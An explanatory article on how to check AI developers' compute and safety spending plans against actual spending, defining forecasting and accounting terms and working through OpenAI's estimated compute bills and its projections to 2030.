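# Checking AI developers' compute and safety spending plans against their past spending

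## What is compared, and how a check is done

AI developers announce how much they will spend on computing power in the coming years. Some have also promised to spend a set amount or share on safety, meaning research and testing to keep AI systems from causing harm. Once those years have passed, anyone with access to a company's accounts can compare its statements with what it spent. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reportedly took in $13bn of revenue in 2025 against a projection of $10bn, and spent $8bn against a target of $9bn. These figures come from a single unnamed source in *OpenAI expects compute spend of around US$600 billion through 2030*, a Reuters story published in The Business Times in February 2026.

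OpenAI's $13bn of revenue was 30% above plan, and the $8bn it "spent" was 11% below. But "spent" cannot have its ordinary meaning here, because a company with that revenue and those costs would have made a profit, and OpenAI made a very large loss. Most of the work in a check goes into problems like this rather than the arithmetic.

### Projections, pledges, contracts and outturns

A *projection* is a company's own estimate of its future spending. The company may revise it freely, and usually says so. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) told analysts that results "could materially differ" from its projections and that it accepted no duty to update them. A check therefore measures how far off a projection was and whether the company tends to miss in the same direction. A miss is not necessarily anyone's fault. The UK's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility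 (OBR), must by law assess its own forecasts every year, and an early edition of its *Forecast evaluation report* explains that "errors" means only the arithmetic difference between the forecast and the result. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report June 2026* (2026) uses "differences" for this and keeps "errors" for mistakes that its staff would have corrected if they had spotted them in time.

A *pledge* is a public promise to spend a certain amount or share, usually without legal force. For example, OpenAI promised in 2023 to give 20% of its computing power to safety work. A company keeps a pledge if it spends at least what it promised, so spending double the stated amount is not a failure, as it would be for a projection. Safety pledges are also harder to check, because accounting rules do not require companies to report safety spending separately.

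A *contractual commitment* is spending that a company has signed for. The nearest formal definition comes from *Disclosure in Management's Discussion and Analysis about Off-Balance Sheet Arrangements*, a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. According to FindLaw's *MD&A Disclosure on Off-Balance Sheet Arrangements and Aggregate Contractual Obligations*, the rule defined a "purchase obligation" as an "enforceable and legally binding" agreement to buy goods or services, and required companies to split the payments into four periods, from less than one year to more than five. The split is useful because an undated total can't be compared with a particular year's spending.

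Signed contracts differ in how firmly they bind the buyer. Under a *take-or-pay* term, the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Some other contracts let the buyer cancel, and some take effect only if certain conditions are met. The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) reports $329.1bn of Microsoft data-centre leases that had not yet begun, some of which depend on such conditions, with start dates as late as the company's fiscal year 2033. Checking a contractual commitment therefore means working out how much falls due each year and what could release the buyer. The binding amount is a minimum for future spending but a poor estimate of the total.

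The *outturn*, a term from public budgeting, is the amount actually spent in the period that a projection or pledge covered. Because it concerns only past spending, the only thing to test is the evidence for it.

### The accounting

*Compute spending* is money spent on renting or running AI chips to do research, train models and serve users. A company can record it in very different places in its accounts.

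*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The company subtracts this cost from profit gradually over the years it expects the asset to last, which accountants call depreciation. For example, $12bn of chips with an assumed life of six years reduces profit by $2bn in each of those years. An *operating cost*, such as wages, electricity or rent, reduces profit in the period it relates to.

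A company that buys its chips reports capex, while a company that rents the same chips reports an operating cost and hardly any capex. OpenAI mostly rents. Its capex in the first quarter of 2026 was $46m, less than that of the software seller Salesforce, according to reporting by The Information cited in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). It also had about $665bn of purchase commitments, most of them long-term deals to rent data centres and chips. Rent already paid or owed is counted among ordinary expenses. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, found $17.2bn of expenses to Microsoft alone in OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025, including $10.6bn under research and development and $6bn under cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving customers. Comparing OpenAI's capex with Microsoft's would therefore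 show almost nothing about which company used more chips. Adding Microsoft's capex to OpenAI's rent would count some machines twice, because part of that rent pays for machines that Microsoft bought.

Leases further complicate what counts as capex. Accountants treat a *finance lease* much like a purchase, typically because it runs for most of the asset's useful life, and an *operating lease* as rent. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capex but not operating leases. In July 2026 it raised the assumed useful life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease used to cover a building's whole assumed life and now covers 60% of it, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases and won't count as capex. Because of this change alone, the company lowered its expected capex for calendar 2026 from $190bn to about $175bn, and said its investment plans were otherwise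 unchanged.

Cash paid and cost charged also differ. A company charges a cost to the period in which it uses the goods or services, but it may pay for them earlier or later. In the quarter from April to June 2026, Microsoft reported capex of $41bn but paid only $35.8bn in cash for property and equipment. The quarter's $5.6bn of finance leases more than account for the $5.2bn gap, because Microsoft counts a finance lease in capex in full when it begins but pays for it over years.

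*Cash burn*, the cash a company spends minus the cash it receives, is narrower still. Reports on AI developers often use it loosely as a measure of spending. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on track to burn $45bn in the year. Since revenue pays for part of the company's costs, its gross spending must be a good deal higher.

An annual total also differs from a *run rate*, or annualised figure, which scales revenue from a recent month or quarter up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is far above the total for the year just ended. RTÉ, relaying The Information, gives OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 as $21.4bn, though the company earned $13bn that year. Both figures can be right. Fortune (2026) puts the annualised figure a year earlier at roughly $6bn. If the rate rose from $6bn to $21.4bn over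 twelve months, revenue for the year would be about $12bn with constant percentage growth and $13.7bn with a straight-line rise, and the reported $13bn lies between the two. The same gap appears in the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), which reports that OpenAI earned $10bn in the third quarter of 2026, or $40bn at a yearly rate, and told investors in September that its run rate was about $50bn.

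### The five steps

1. Fix the wording and the date of the claim. The Reuters source said that OpenAI was targeting roughly $600bn of compute *spend* through 2030. The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) has the company expecting to *commit* roughly $600bn to AI infrastructure through 2030, and a buyer can commit money in 2030 that it pays in 2035. The date matters because companies revise their projections, and each dated edition, or *vintage*, is a separate claim. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that OpenAI expected about $200bn of revenue in 2030, and noted that its figures were older than its latest computing deals. By February 2026 the revenue projection was above $280bn. Anyone free to pick among vintages can pick a flattering one or a damning one, so it is better to choose by a rule. The OBR's *Evaluating forecast accuracy* describes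 one: the office always scores its two most recent March forecasts, which gives it a consistent series of results one and two years ahead, and then adds a significant older forecast worth revisiting.

2. Fix the *scope*: which costs, which entity and which dates the figure covers. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34bn according to Zitron, about four times the $8bn that it supposedly "spent". The likeliest reading is that the $8bn and the $9bn target both refer to cash burn, although the Reuters source did not say so. Somebody who missed this and set the $34bn against the $9bn target would report an overshoot of 278%. Dates cause similar trouble. OpenAI's $665bn of purchase commitments exceeds the $600bn it meant to spend on compute through 2030, which is no contradiction if some of the contracts run past 2030 or cover things other than compute. Fiscal years need attention too: Microsoft's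 fiscal 2027 began in July 2026.

3. Find the outturn, or, if the period is not over, a *baseline*, meaning the past spending against which to compare the claim. Published audited accounts are the best evidence. OpenAI had not published any when its 2025 figures leaked, so the outturn for that year rests on audited documents that Zitron saw and that, he says, the Financial Times verified independently. A statement by a company's finance chief is weaker than audited accounts, and a figure from one anonymous source is weaker still. Even good accounts may lack the number the check calls for. The cost lines that Zitron lists for OpenAI are cost of revenue, research and development, sales and marketing, and general and administrative, with nothing separate for compute or for safety.

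4. Put both figures on the same scope and period. Suppose Microsoft's capex for 2026 comes out at exactly $175bn. Set against the old forecast of $190bn, that is a shortfall of 8%, but the whole of it comes from the change in lease accounting, and against the restated forecast the difference is zero. Comparisons between companies need the same care. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in its own revenue and OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, so a ratio of spending to revenue means something different at each of them. Where a conversion takes an assumption, the checker should write it down and carry it into the last step.

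5. Score the difference and state its uncertainty. Rounding alone can be enough to blur a result. A target of $9bn could stand for anything from $8.5bn to $9.5bn, and a result of $8bn for anything from $7.5bn to $8.5bn, so the apparent underspend of 11% could be as large as 21% or nothing at all. A single year also says little about whether a company forecasts well.

### Four formulas

The *percentage error* is (A − F) / F, where A is actual spending and F is forecast spending. If a company forecast $40bn and spent $50bn, the error is 10/40, or +25%. If it spent $30bn, the error is −25%.

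Forecasters disagree about whether to divide the error by the forecast or by the actual figure. Katti, in *Some observations on the measurement of forecast error and accuracy*, argues for the actual figure because the aim is to learn how far the forecast strayed from the actual, not the reverse. In the first example, that gives 20% instead of 25%. Either choice introduces a bias. When the error is divided by the actual figure, a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, which happens when it predicts zero, while a forecast that is too high can be wrong by any amount. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, points out that a business that chooses forecasting methods by their average error on this measure will therefore systematically pick those that predict too low. Dividing by the forecast reverses the bias. It also shows how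 far above or below the announced sum the company's spending ended up, which is the natural question about an announcement. It works well for small misses but badly for large ones, which are common where spending can double in a year.

The *log ratio*, ln(A/F), where ln is the natural logarithm, removes the bias. If a developer forecasts $20bn and spends $40bn, the log ratio is ln 2, or +0.69. If it spends $10bn, the log ratio is ln ½, or −0.69, so doubling and halving count as misses of equal size. The percentage errors are +100% and −50%, and their average of +25% could be mistaken for a habit of overspending. (Tofallis divides the prediction by the actual value, which only reverses the sign.) For small misses, the log ratio is close to the percentage error, so a 5% overshoot has a log ratio of 0.049.

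Log ratios also add up across successive projections. If a company first projects $20bn, later raises the projection to $30bn and finally spends $36bn, the revision contributes ln(30/20) = 0.41 and the remaining error contributes ln(36/30) = 0.18, for a total of 0.59 between the first projection and actual spending. The measure can't be used when the actual figure is zero or negative, as with a pledge on which a company spent nothing, or cash burn once a company takes in more cash than it pays out.

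The *implied growth rate* is the constant yearly growth that spending would need in order to reach a projected total. With first-year spending S and total T, one solves

S(1 + x + x² + ...) = T

for x, with one term in the bracket for each year. Here x is the factor by which spending multiplies each year, so x = 1.5 means growth of 50%. Suppose a company spends $10bn in the first of three years and projects $70bn for the three together. Then 1 + x + x² = 7, which gives x = 2: spending has to double every year, from $10bn to $20bn to $40bn. Over longer periods a spreadsheet finds x by trial.

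The required growth rate depends heavily on the starting figure and on whether the total includes that year. If the company's first-year spending on the same scope was $20bn rather than $10bn, the required growth falls from 100% a year to about 16%. If the $10bn was spent in the year before the three-year period, the equation becomes 10(x + x² + x³) = 70, and the required growth is about 49% a year. Real spending seldom grows at a constant rate, so x is best read as a summary of how steep the claimed growth is, not as a prediction for any single year.

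The *safety share* is safety spending divided by a stated total. A developer that spends $30m on safety research can truthfully report a share of 10% if the total is its $300m research budget, or 2% if the total is its $1.5bn compute bill. The total also needs a date, because a fixed sum equal to 10% of a company's compute on the day of a promise is only 2% once that compute has grown fivefold. Finally, the share depends on which work counts as safety, which the company usually decides.

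### When there is no outturn yet

Several of the largest announced totals run to 2030, so the actual figures won't be known for years. Until then, other comparisons can make such a claim look more or less plausible, but none can settle it.

- With past growth: work out the implied growth rate and set it beside the growth that the company, or one like it, has managed before.
- With earlier vintages: line up successive editions of the same projection and see how far it has moved and which way, as when OpenAI's compute total went from about $600bn in February 2026 to $856bn in a July presentation, a change reported by Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.
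- With similar projects: find out how often comparable building projects finished on time and within budget, and start from that record when judging the new one.
- With physical construction: look at the buildings, power supply and chips already on a site and ask whether they are consistent with the money the company says it is spending there.

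## OpenAI's past compute bill, estimated from outside

OpenAI publishes no accounts. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), and *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that it aims to go public in 2027. Until then, outsiders have to build a baseline for its compute spending from leaks, press reports and physical evidence.

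Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much computing power AI developers use, estimates that OpenAI spent about $7bn on compute in 2024, with about $5bn going to research and training and about $2bn to *inference* (running finished models for users). Only about $500m of the $5bn paid for *final training runs*, the runs that directly produced the models OpenAI released. The rest went on experiments, test runs, generating training data and other research.

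### Where the $7bn comes from

The Information and The New York Times reported three compute costs for 2024 from documents that OpenAI gave investors that September: $3bn for training, $1.8bn for inference and $1bn for research. The research cost was "amortized", or spread over multiple years, so the $1bn was only the part charged to 2024. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years and doubled the figure to $2bn, which brings the total to $6.8bn.

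The total depends heavily on that guess. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, research compute was $3bn and the total was $7.8bn. If the $1bn was the whole cost, the total was $5.8bn. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research either, so Epoch AI combines them as $5bn of research and development (R&D) compute.

This record of past spending is also partly a projection, because the documents date from September 2024, before the last quarter of the year had begun. Epoch AI checked it against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7bn and its widely reported heavy losses, which together mean that the company spent much more than $4bn. The check is loose, since a compute bill of $5bn or $9bn would also have passed it.

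### Costing the final training runs

To arrive at the $500m, Epoch AI estimated the cost of each OpenAI model separately. It included models released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, reasoning that a model comes out some months after the company pays for its training.

GPT-4.5, the largest, has the most direct estimate. Epoch AI used a low and a high value (the 10th and 90th percentiles) for three quantities:

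- 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, judging from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate;
- 90 to 165 days of training, probably from May to September 2024;
- a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip for each hour.

Multiplying the middle values, roughly 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.12 an hour, gives about $390m. The three low values give $130m and the three high values give $1.19bn, though the three quantities are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. If they vary independently, the 10th-to-90th-percentile range for the cost is about $200m to $750m.

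For the other models, Epoch AI had better evidence about the amount of calculation than about the chips. It estimated the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, and converted them into rent:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

GPT-4o, the main ChatGPT model of 2024, took somewhere between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An H100 chip can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If a training run achieves 30% of that peak speed (its utilisation) and each chip costs $2 an hour, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $37m. The range for the video model Sora Turbo is far wider, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, or about $2m to $187m on the same assumptions. For OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o1, Epoch AI allowed between 1% and 30% of the compute of the models they were built on.

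Using the middle values, GPT-4.5 accounts for about four-fifths of the $500m, so the figure depends heavily on how many chips were running in Arizona and for how long. The broader finding depends less on these inputs, because even if GPT-4.5's final run cost the full $1.19bn, that would be only 24% of the $5bn.

### Renting and owning

Multiplying chip-hours by a rental price is one of two methods that Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, compared across several dozen large models. The other, *amortised hardware cost*, suits a developer that owns its chips. It charges a training run with the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts:

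cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × (hours used ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and the factor of 0.32 corresponds to a chip losing about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out. If a chip is worth $30,000 with its share of servers and cabling, using it for 90 days costs an owner about $2,400 plus electricity, while renting it for the same period at $2 an hour costs $4,320. For the models Cottier and colleagues examined, the rental method gave costs about twice as high on average. They preferred the amortised method because most developers of large models either owned their chips or had private deals below the public rental price.

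Neither method gives the price of buying the hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $40m by the amortised method, and that the chips and equipment used for it cost $800m to buy. The owner keeps the hardware after the run, so most of the $800m should be attributed to later work.

OpenAI rented almost all of its chips in 2024, so its bill for the year is a fair measure of the compute it had that year, with no need to guess at a depreciation schedule. The rent included the cost of buildings and electricity, as well as the cloud company's profit. It excluded the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in Microsoft's own products.

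OpenAI's cloud bill will track its computing power less closely if it starts to buy hardware, because its own chips would add computing power without adding to that bill. Its tiny capital spending in early 2026 indicates that it has bought little so far, but it has arranged for a custom chip from Broadcom, a chip designer. Changes in rental prices also affect the bill. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), hourly prices had risen by around 30% in 2026 by May, so a larger bill doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more computing.

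### A test on two companies with published accounts

Until January 2026, the evidence that final training runs make up a small share of R&D compute spending came from one company in one year. That month, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong, with listing documents that disclosed what they had spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated Epoch AI's calculation with those figures, again pairing each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

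| | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn (estimated) | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141m (disclosed) | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216m (disclosed) | 12.3% |

All three companies spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs, despite large differences in size and business. Denain and Wu conclude that the OpenAI result was not a fluke, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Cottier and colleagues assumed in 2024 that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The shares in the table imply multiples of about 10 for OpenAI, 4.4 for MiniMax and 8 for Z.ai. The two sets of multiples differ somewhat in scope, because a company's yearly R&D compute includes work on models released much later or never.

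The exact shares are much less certain. MiniMax's depends on Hailuo 02, a video model that cost anywhere from $5m to $51m to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's disclosed figure covers only compute services it bought from others, not its own hardware, so its true share may be below 12.3%. The listing documents supplied only the totals, so Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from FLOP, utilisation and rental prices.

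These are all shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, with failed jobs and idle time between tests, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of dollars. The comparison also doesn't show whether lagging companies need less experimentation because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Two small companies' accounts also can't show whether OpenAI spent $5bn or $7bn on R&D compute.

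### The 2025 figure

In September 2026, Epoch AI launched a database of who uses the world's AI chips. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud compute spending at $6.8bn in 2024 and $16.3bn in 2025, a rise of 140%. The 2025 figure comes from press reports. About half of the 2025 spending, $8bn, went on R&D.

The database also provides a physical check. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated how many chips that much power could run, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would do the same work), with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

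Epoch AI then made a second estimate from the spending figures. It divided OpenAI's run rate of spending at the end of each year by the hourly price of a chip. For the end of 2025, this gave 1.64 million H100s (a run rate of about $21.5bn at $1.50 per chip-hour), within 6% of the estimate from power. The reported $16.3bn is thus consistent with the number of chips that OpenAI could plausibly run.

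The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100-equivalents and power implies 384,000. The ranges overlap, so the gap could be noise. It could also mean that OpenAI paid more per hour than Epoch AI assumed, or that the $6.8bn figure, which relies on a guess about amortisation, is somewhat too high.

A projection of OpenAI's compute spending needs the growth rate of the bill, because capacity has grown faster. In 2025 the bill grew 2.4-fold, while power capacity grew about 3.2-fold and computing capacity about 4.5-fold. The gap arises partly because the bill covers the full year while capacity is measured at year-end, and partly because newer chips do more work per watt and per dollar.

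Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft supplies when businesses use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, because until 2026 OpenAI received 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received none of that revenue, which strengthens the case for leaving the chips out. Epoch AI does count the compute behind Anthropic's equivalent sales, because Anthropic pays for it. Including Microsoft's chips would raise the estimate of OpenAI's capacity by up to about 25%, although in May Epoch AI had allowed for as much as 50%.

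### Against the leaked accounts

The audited figures that Zitron obtained in June 2026 don't list compute separately, but they constrain how much OpenAI could have spent on it. His earlier *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* reports leaked records of OpenAI's inference spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute (Epoch AI) | $5bn | about $8bn |
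| Inference compute (Epoch AI) | $1.8bn | about $8bn |
| All R&D costs (audited) | $7.81bn | $19.18bn |
| All cost of revenue (audited) | $2.65bn | $7.5bn |
| Inference at Azure (leaked) | $3.77bn | $8.67bn to September |

Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 don't exceed the audited figures, leaving $2.8bn of R&D costs for salaries, data and other expenses. The audited figures are therefore consistent with the estimates but don't confirm them.

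OpenAI's accounts for 2025 match Epoch AI's estimates less closely. Microsoft alone charged OpenAI $10.6bn under R&D, while Epoch AI estimated $8bn for R&D compute from all suppliers. Microsoft's charges under all headings were $17.2bn, which also exceeds Epoch AI's total of $16.3bn, even though OpenAI rented compute from other companies too. Some of the $17.2bn may not be for compute, because Microsoft was also entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, or about $2.6bn. Subtracting that leaves $14.6bn. Epoch AI's total then looks reasonable, though it is more likely to be too low than too high.

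The Azure records are harder to explain. They show $3.77bn of inference in 2024, twice Epoch AI's figure and more than OpenAI's total cost of revenue for the year. Zitron wrote at the time that he could not reconcile them with earlier reporting. One possible explanation is that OpenAI also runs models for research, for example to generate training data, and that Azure recorded this as inference while OpenAI's accountants put it under R&D. No published document confirms this or rules it out. If OpenAI spent $6.8bn on compute in 2024 and $3.77bn of that went to serving users, only about $3bn went to R&D, and the final training runs' share of R&D compute rises from 10% to 16%.

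The yearly totals make a better baseline than the split between research and serving users. For 2024, a range of $6bn to $8bn allows for uncertainty about amortisation. For 2025, $16bn is a fair central figure, but any check that uses it should also be run with $18bn.

### Which figure to set beside a projection

Training costs for single models are the wrong baseline for a company-wide projection, though they get far more publicity than company-wide bills. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50bn on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure of $16.3bn. Compared with the $500m that Epoch AI estimates for all the final training runs of the 2024 models, $50bn looks like a hundredfold increase, and compared with the $40m for GPT-4, more than a thousandfold.

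Part of that exaggeration comes from using an older year, but most comes from using the cost of a training run instead of the whole compute bill. In 2024, OpenAI's whole compute bill was about 14 times the cost of its final training runs and about 17 times the cost of GPT-4.5's final run. A checker can't reliably estimate the whole bill from a training run's cost, because R&D compute cost about 4 to 10 times as much as final runs across the three companies, before adding the compute used to serve users.

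## OpenAI's compute projections to 2030

OpenAI's $50bn compute budget for 2026 covers the first year of a much longer plan. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced the first large total in 2025. The press reported the later totals, citing investor documents and unnamed people.

In February 2026, The Business Times published a projected total for OpenAI's compute spending to 2030, from the same Reuters source as the company's 2025 results. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives a slightly larger total, which The Information took from internal documents early in 2026. Two more projections date from July. The Wall Street Journal reported one of them. Hess (2026) repeats it in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, as do the Chinese journalists 鲍 and 张 in *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. The Financial Times found the other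 in a presentation that OpenAI had prepared for a computing deal. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* and Stan both give the presentation's contents.

| Date of figure | Amount | Period | Scope as described | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.4tn | None given | Developing 30 gigawatts of capacity | The Business Times |
| February 2026 | About $600bn | Through 2030 | Total compute spend | The Business Times |
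| Early 2026 | $665bn | Through 2030 | Training and running models | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | $750bn | By 2030 | Compute, or future cloud infrastructure | Hess; 鲍 and 张 |
| July 2026 | About $856bn | 2026–2030 | Computing power and infrastructure | Stan |

### Which totals match

OpenAI's $1.4tn figure and its later totals measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI cut its plan by more than half in February and then restored part of it. The $1.4tn was the cost of developing 30 gigawatts, with no end date. The later totals are what OpenAI expects to spend through 2030, mostly on renting capacity that other companies own. A data centre finished in 2029 would count in full towards the $1.4tn, but only a year or two of its rent would count towards the later totals.

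The two totals from early 2026 differ by $65bn, or 11%, and neither report explains why. The Decoder's summary calls the $665bn "cash burn". This must be a mistake, because the yearly burn forecasts in the same article add up to only $179bn for 2026–2030. OpenAI's purchase commitments also total $665bn, but this seems to be a coincidence.

Hess treats the $750bn as a revision of the $600bn, a rise of 25%, and these two are the most comparable of the figures. The $856bn dates from the same month as the $750bn, so the $106bn gap is more likely a difference in scope than a change of plan. "Computing power and infrastructure" could include hardware that OpenAI buys for itself, such as its custom Broadcom chips, which a total for cloud services would leave out. Stan gives a similar warning about comparing the $856bn with February's $600bn. OpenAI therefore raised its projection by between 25%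 and 43% in five months, depending on how much of the larger rise comes from differences in definition.

No newer compute total seems to have come out by early December 2026. Reports that month updated OpenAI's revenue and cash burn forecasts for 2026 and 2027, but not this total.

### The 2025 targets

Only 2025 is complete. The Reuters source said OpenAI "spent" $8bn that year. This is almost certainly cash burn, because it matches the 2025 result in The Information's table of OpenAI's burn forecasts, which The Decoder reproduces. The table also includes a $9bn forecast for 2025, made in the third quarter of that year.

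The Financial Times also arrived at about $8bn, starting from OpenAI's audited loss. According to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026), the newspaper subtracted an accounting charge of roughly $30bn and other non-cash costs, including share-based pay and Microsoft computing credits. Because the $8bn leaves out computing paid for with those credits, it can't be converted into even a rough compute figure. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute bill for the year is twice as large.

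OpenAI's score for 2025 also depends on the vintage:

| | Forecast | Outturn | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, forecast given to Reuters | $10bn | $13.1bn | +31% |
| Revenue, forecast in The Information | $13.0bn | $13.1bn | +1% |
| Cash burn, forecast of early 2025 | $7bn | $8bn | +14% |
| Cash burn, forecast of third quarter 2025 | $9bn | $8bn | −11% |

The Reuters story uses the most flattering pair of comparisons from this table. It compares revenue with the lower of two forecasts and cash burn with the higher. Against the forecast from early 2025, OpenAI burned more than it had planned. The choice may not have been deliberate, but a checker can't assume that two targets in one news story came from the same plan.

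None of these rows covers compute spending, and OpenAI's compute target for 2025, if it had one, isn't public. The nearest substitute is its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. This was 33%, against a target of 46%. On revenue of $13.1bn, the target would have allowed costs of $7.1bn, while the actual margin implies $8.8bn, or 24% more. OpenAI had to buy extra capacity at short notice and at higher prices because demand exceeded its expectations. The audited accounts put cost of revenue at $7.5bn, so the adjusted margin must be calculated differently, and the 24% is only a rough guide. This is the only evidence about compute, and it suggests that OpenAI spent more than planned in a year that Reuters' source described as under target.

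### How far the forecasts move

OpenAI's cash-burn forecasts have been public for longer than its compute totals. In the table below, a minus sign means OpenAI expects to pay out more cash than it receives. The first three rows come from The Decoder, the May and July totals come from Stan, and the December row comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

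| Forecast made | 2026 | 2027 | Total for 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | −$8bn | −$20bn | +$14bn |
| Third quarter 2025 | −$17bn | −$35bn | −$69bn |
| Early 2026 | −$25bn | −$57bn | −$179bn |
| May 2026 | | | −$305bn |
| July 2026 | | | −$278bn |
| December 2026 | −$45bn | −$40bn | |

Within about a year and a half, OpenAI went from expecting a small surplus over the five years to expecting a deficit of $278bn. Stan calls the July figure an improvement, and it is 9% better than May's, but it is also 55% worse than the one from early 2026. (The May and July figures are for "free cash flow", which may differ slightly from The Information's measure of burn.)

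For 2026, the log ratios of the successive revisions are 0.75, 0.39 and 0.59. They add up to 1.73, so the latest forecast is 5.6 times the first. The widely quoted overshoot of 80% compares December's $45bn with the $25bn forecast early in the year. The five-year total had already grown by $126bn in May, and some of that increase may have been for 2026, so the overshoot against OpenAI's most recent internal forecast could be smaller.

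December's forecast for cash burn in 2027, by contrast, fell from $57bn to $40bn. OpenAI now expects to burn $85bn across 2026 and 2027, slightly more than the $82bn it expected early in 2026. Its revenue forecasts changed much more. Early in 2026, OpenAI expected revenue of $30bn that year and about $62bn in 2027. It now expects $35bn and about $105bn, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

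Adding revenue to burn gives a rough figure for the cash OpenAI pays out. It assumes that customers pay at once and leaves out anything OpenAI pays for in shares or credits. On this measure, expected outgoings for 2026 rose from $55bn to $80bn (45%), and for the two years together from $174bn to $225bn (29%). Burn is the difference between two large numbers, so a moderate change in either can change burn by a very large percentage. Outgoings are therefore a better guide to the change in OpenAI's spending plans, which is still large.

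Part-year results can mislead too. *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI burned $2.5bn in the first half of 2025. Doubling that would have given $5bn for the year, well short of the $8bn it actually burned. Spending also sped up in the second half of 2026.

These revisions suggest how uncertain the compute total is. The forecast of outgoings for 2026 changed by 45% during that year, and the compute total to 2030 changed by 25% to 43% in five months. The total still has four years to run, so it is probably accurate to no better than about 40% either way, which for $856bn gives a range of roughly $600bn to $1.2tn. This range is a rule of thumb based on a handful of revisions, not a statistical estimate.

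### The growth that each total needs

If the totals cover the five years from 2026 to 2030, and OpenAI spends the budgeted $50bn in the first of them, the implied growth rate comes from solving

50 × (1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴) = T

where T is the total in billions of dollars. For $600bn, the bracket has to equal 12, which gives x = 1.45, or growth of 45% a year.

| Total | Yearly growth from $50bn | Spending in 2030 at that growth | Yearly growth from $60bn |
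|---|---|---|---|
| $600bn | 45% | $221bn | 35% |
| $750bn | 57% | $304bn | 47% |
| $856bn | 65% | $366bn | 54% |

The last column is included because OpenAI may well spend more than $50bn on compute in 2026. In the July presentation, compute and infrastructure make up 77% of spending over the five years. If the same share applied to the $80bn of outgoings now expected for 2026, compute would cost about $61bn. The share probably varies from year to year, so this estimate is only a reason to try a second starting figure.

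All of these rates are far below the tripling from 2025 to 2026, and below the 140% by which Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's bill grew in 2025. But percentage growth gets harder to sustain as the base grows. OpenAI's compute spending is due to rise by about $34bn from 2025 to 2026. On the path to $856bn, it would rise by $32bn in 2027 and by more than $140bn in 2030, nearly nine times what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025. A record of tripling a $16bn bill isn't much evidence that suppliers can build that much capacity or that anyone will pay for it. The tripling isn't fully established either, since the $50bn is a budget for a year that has not yet ended.

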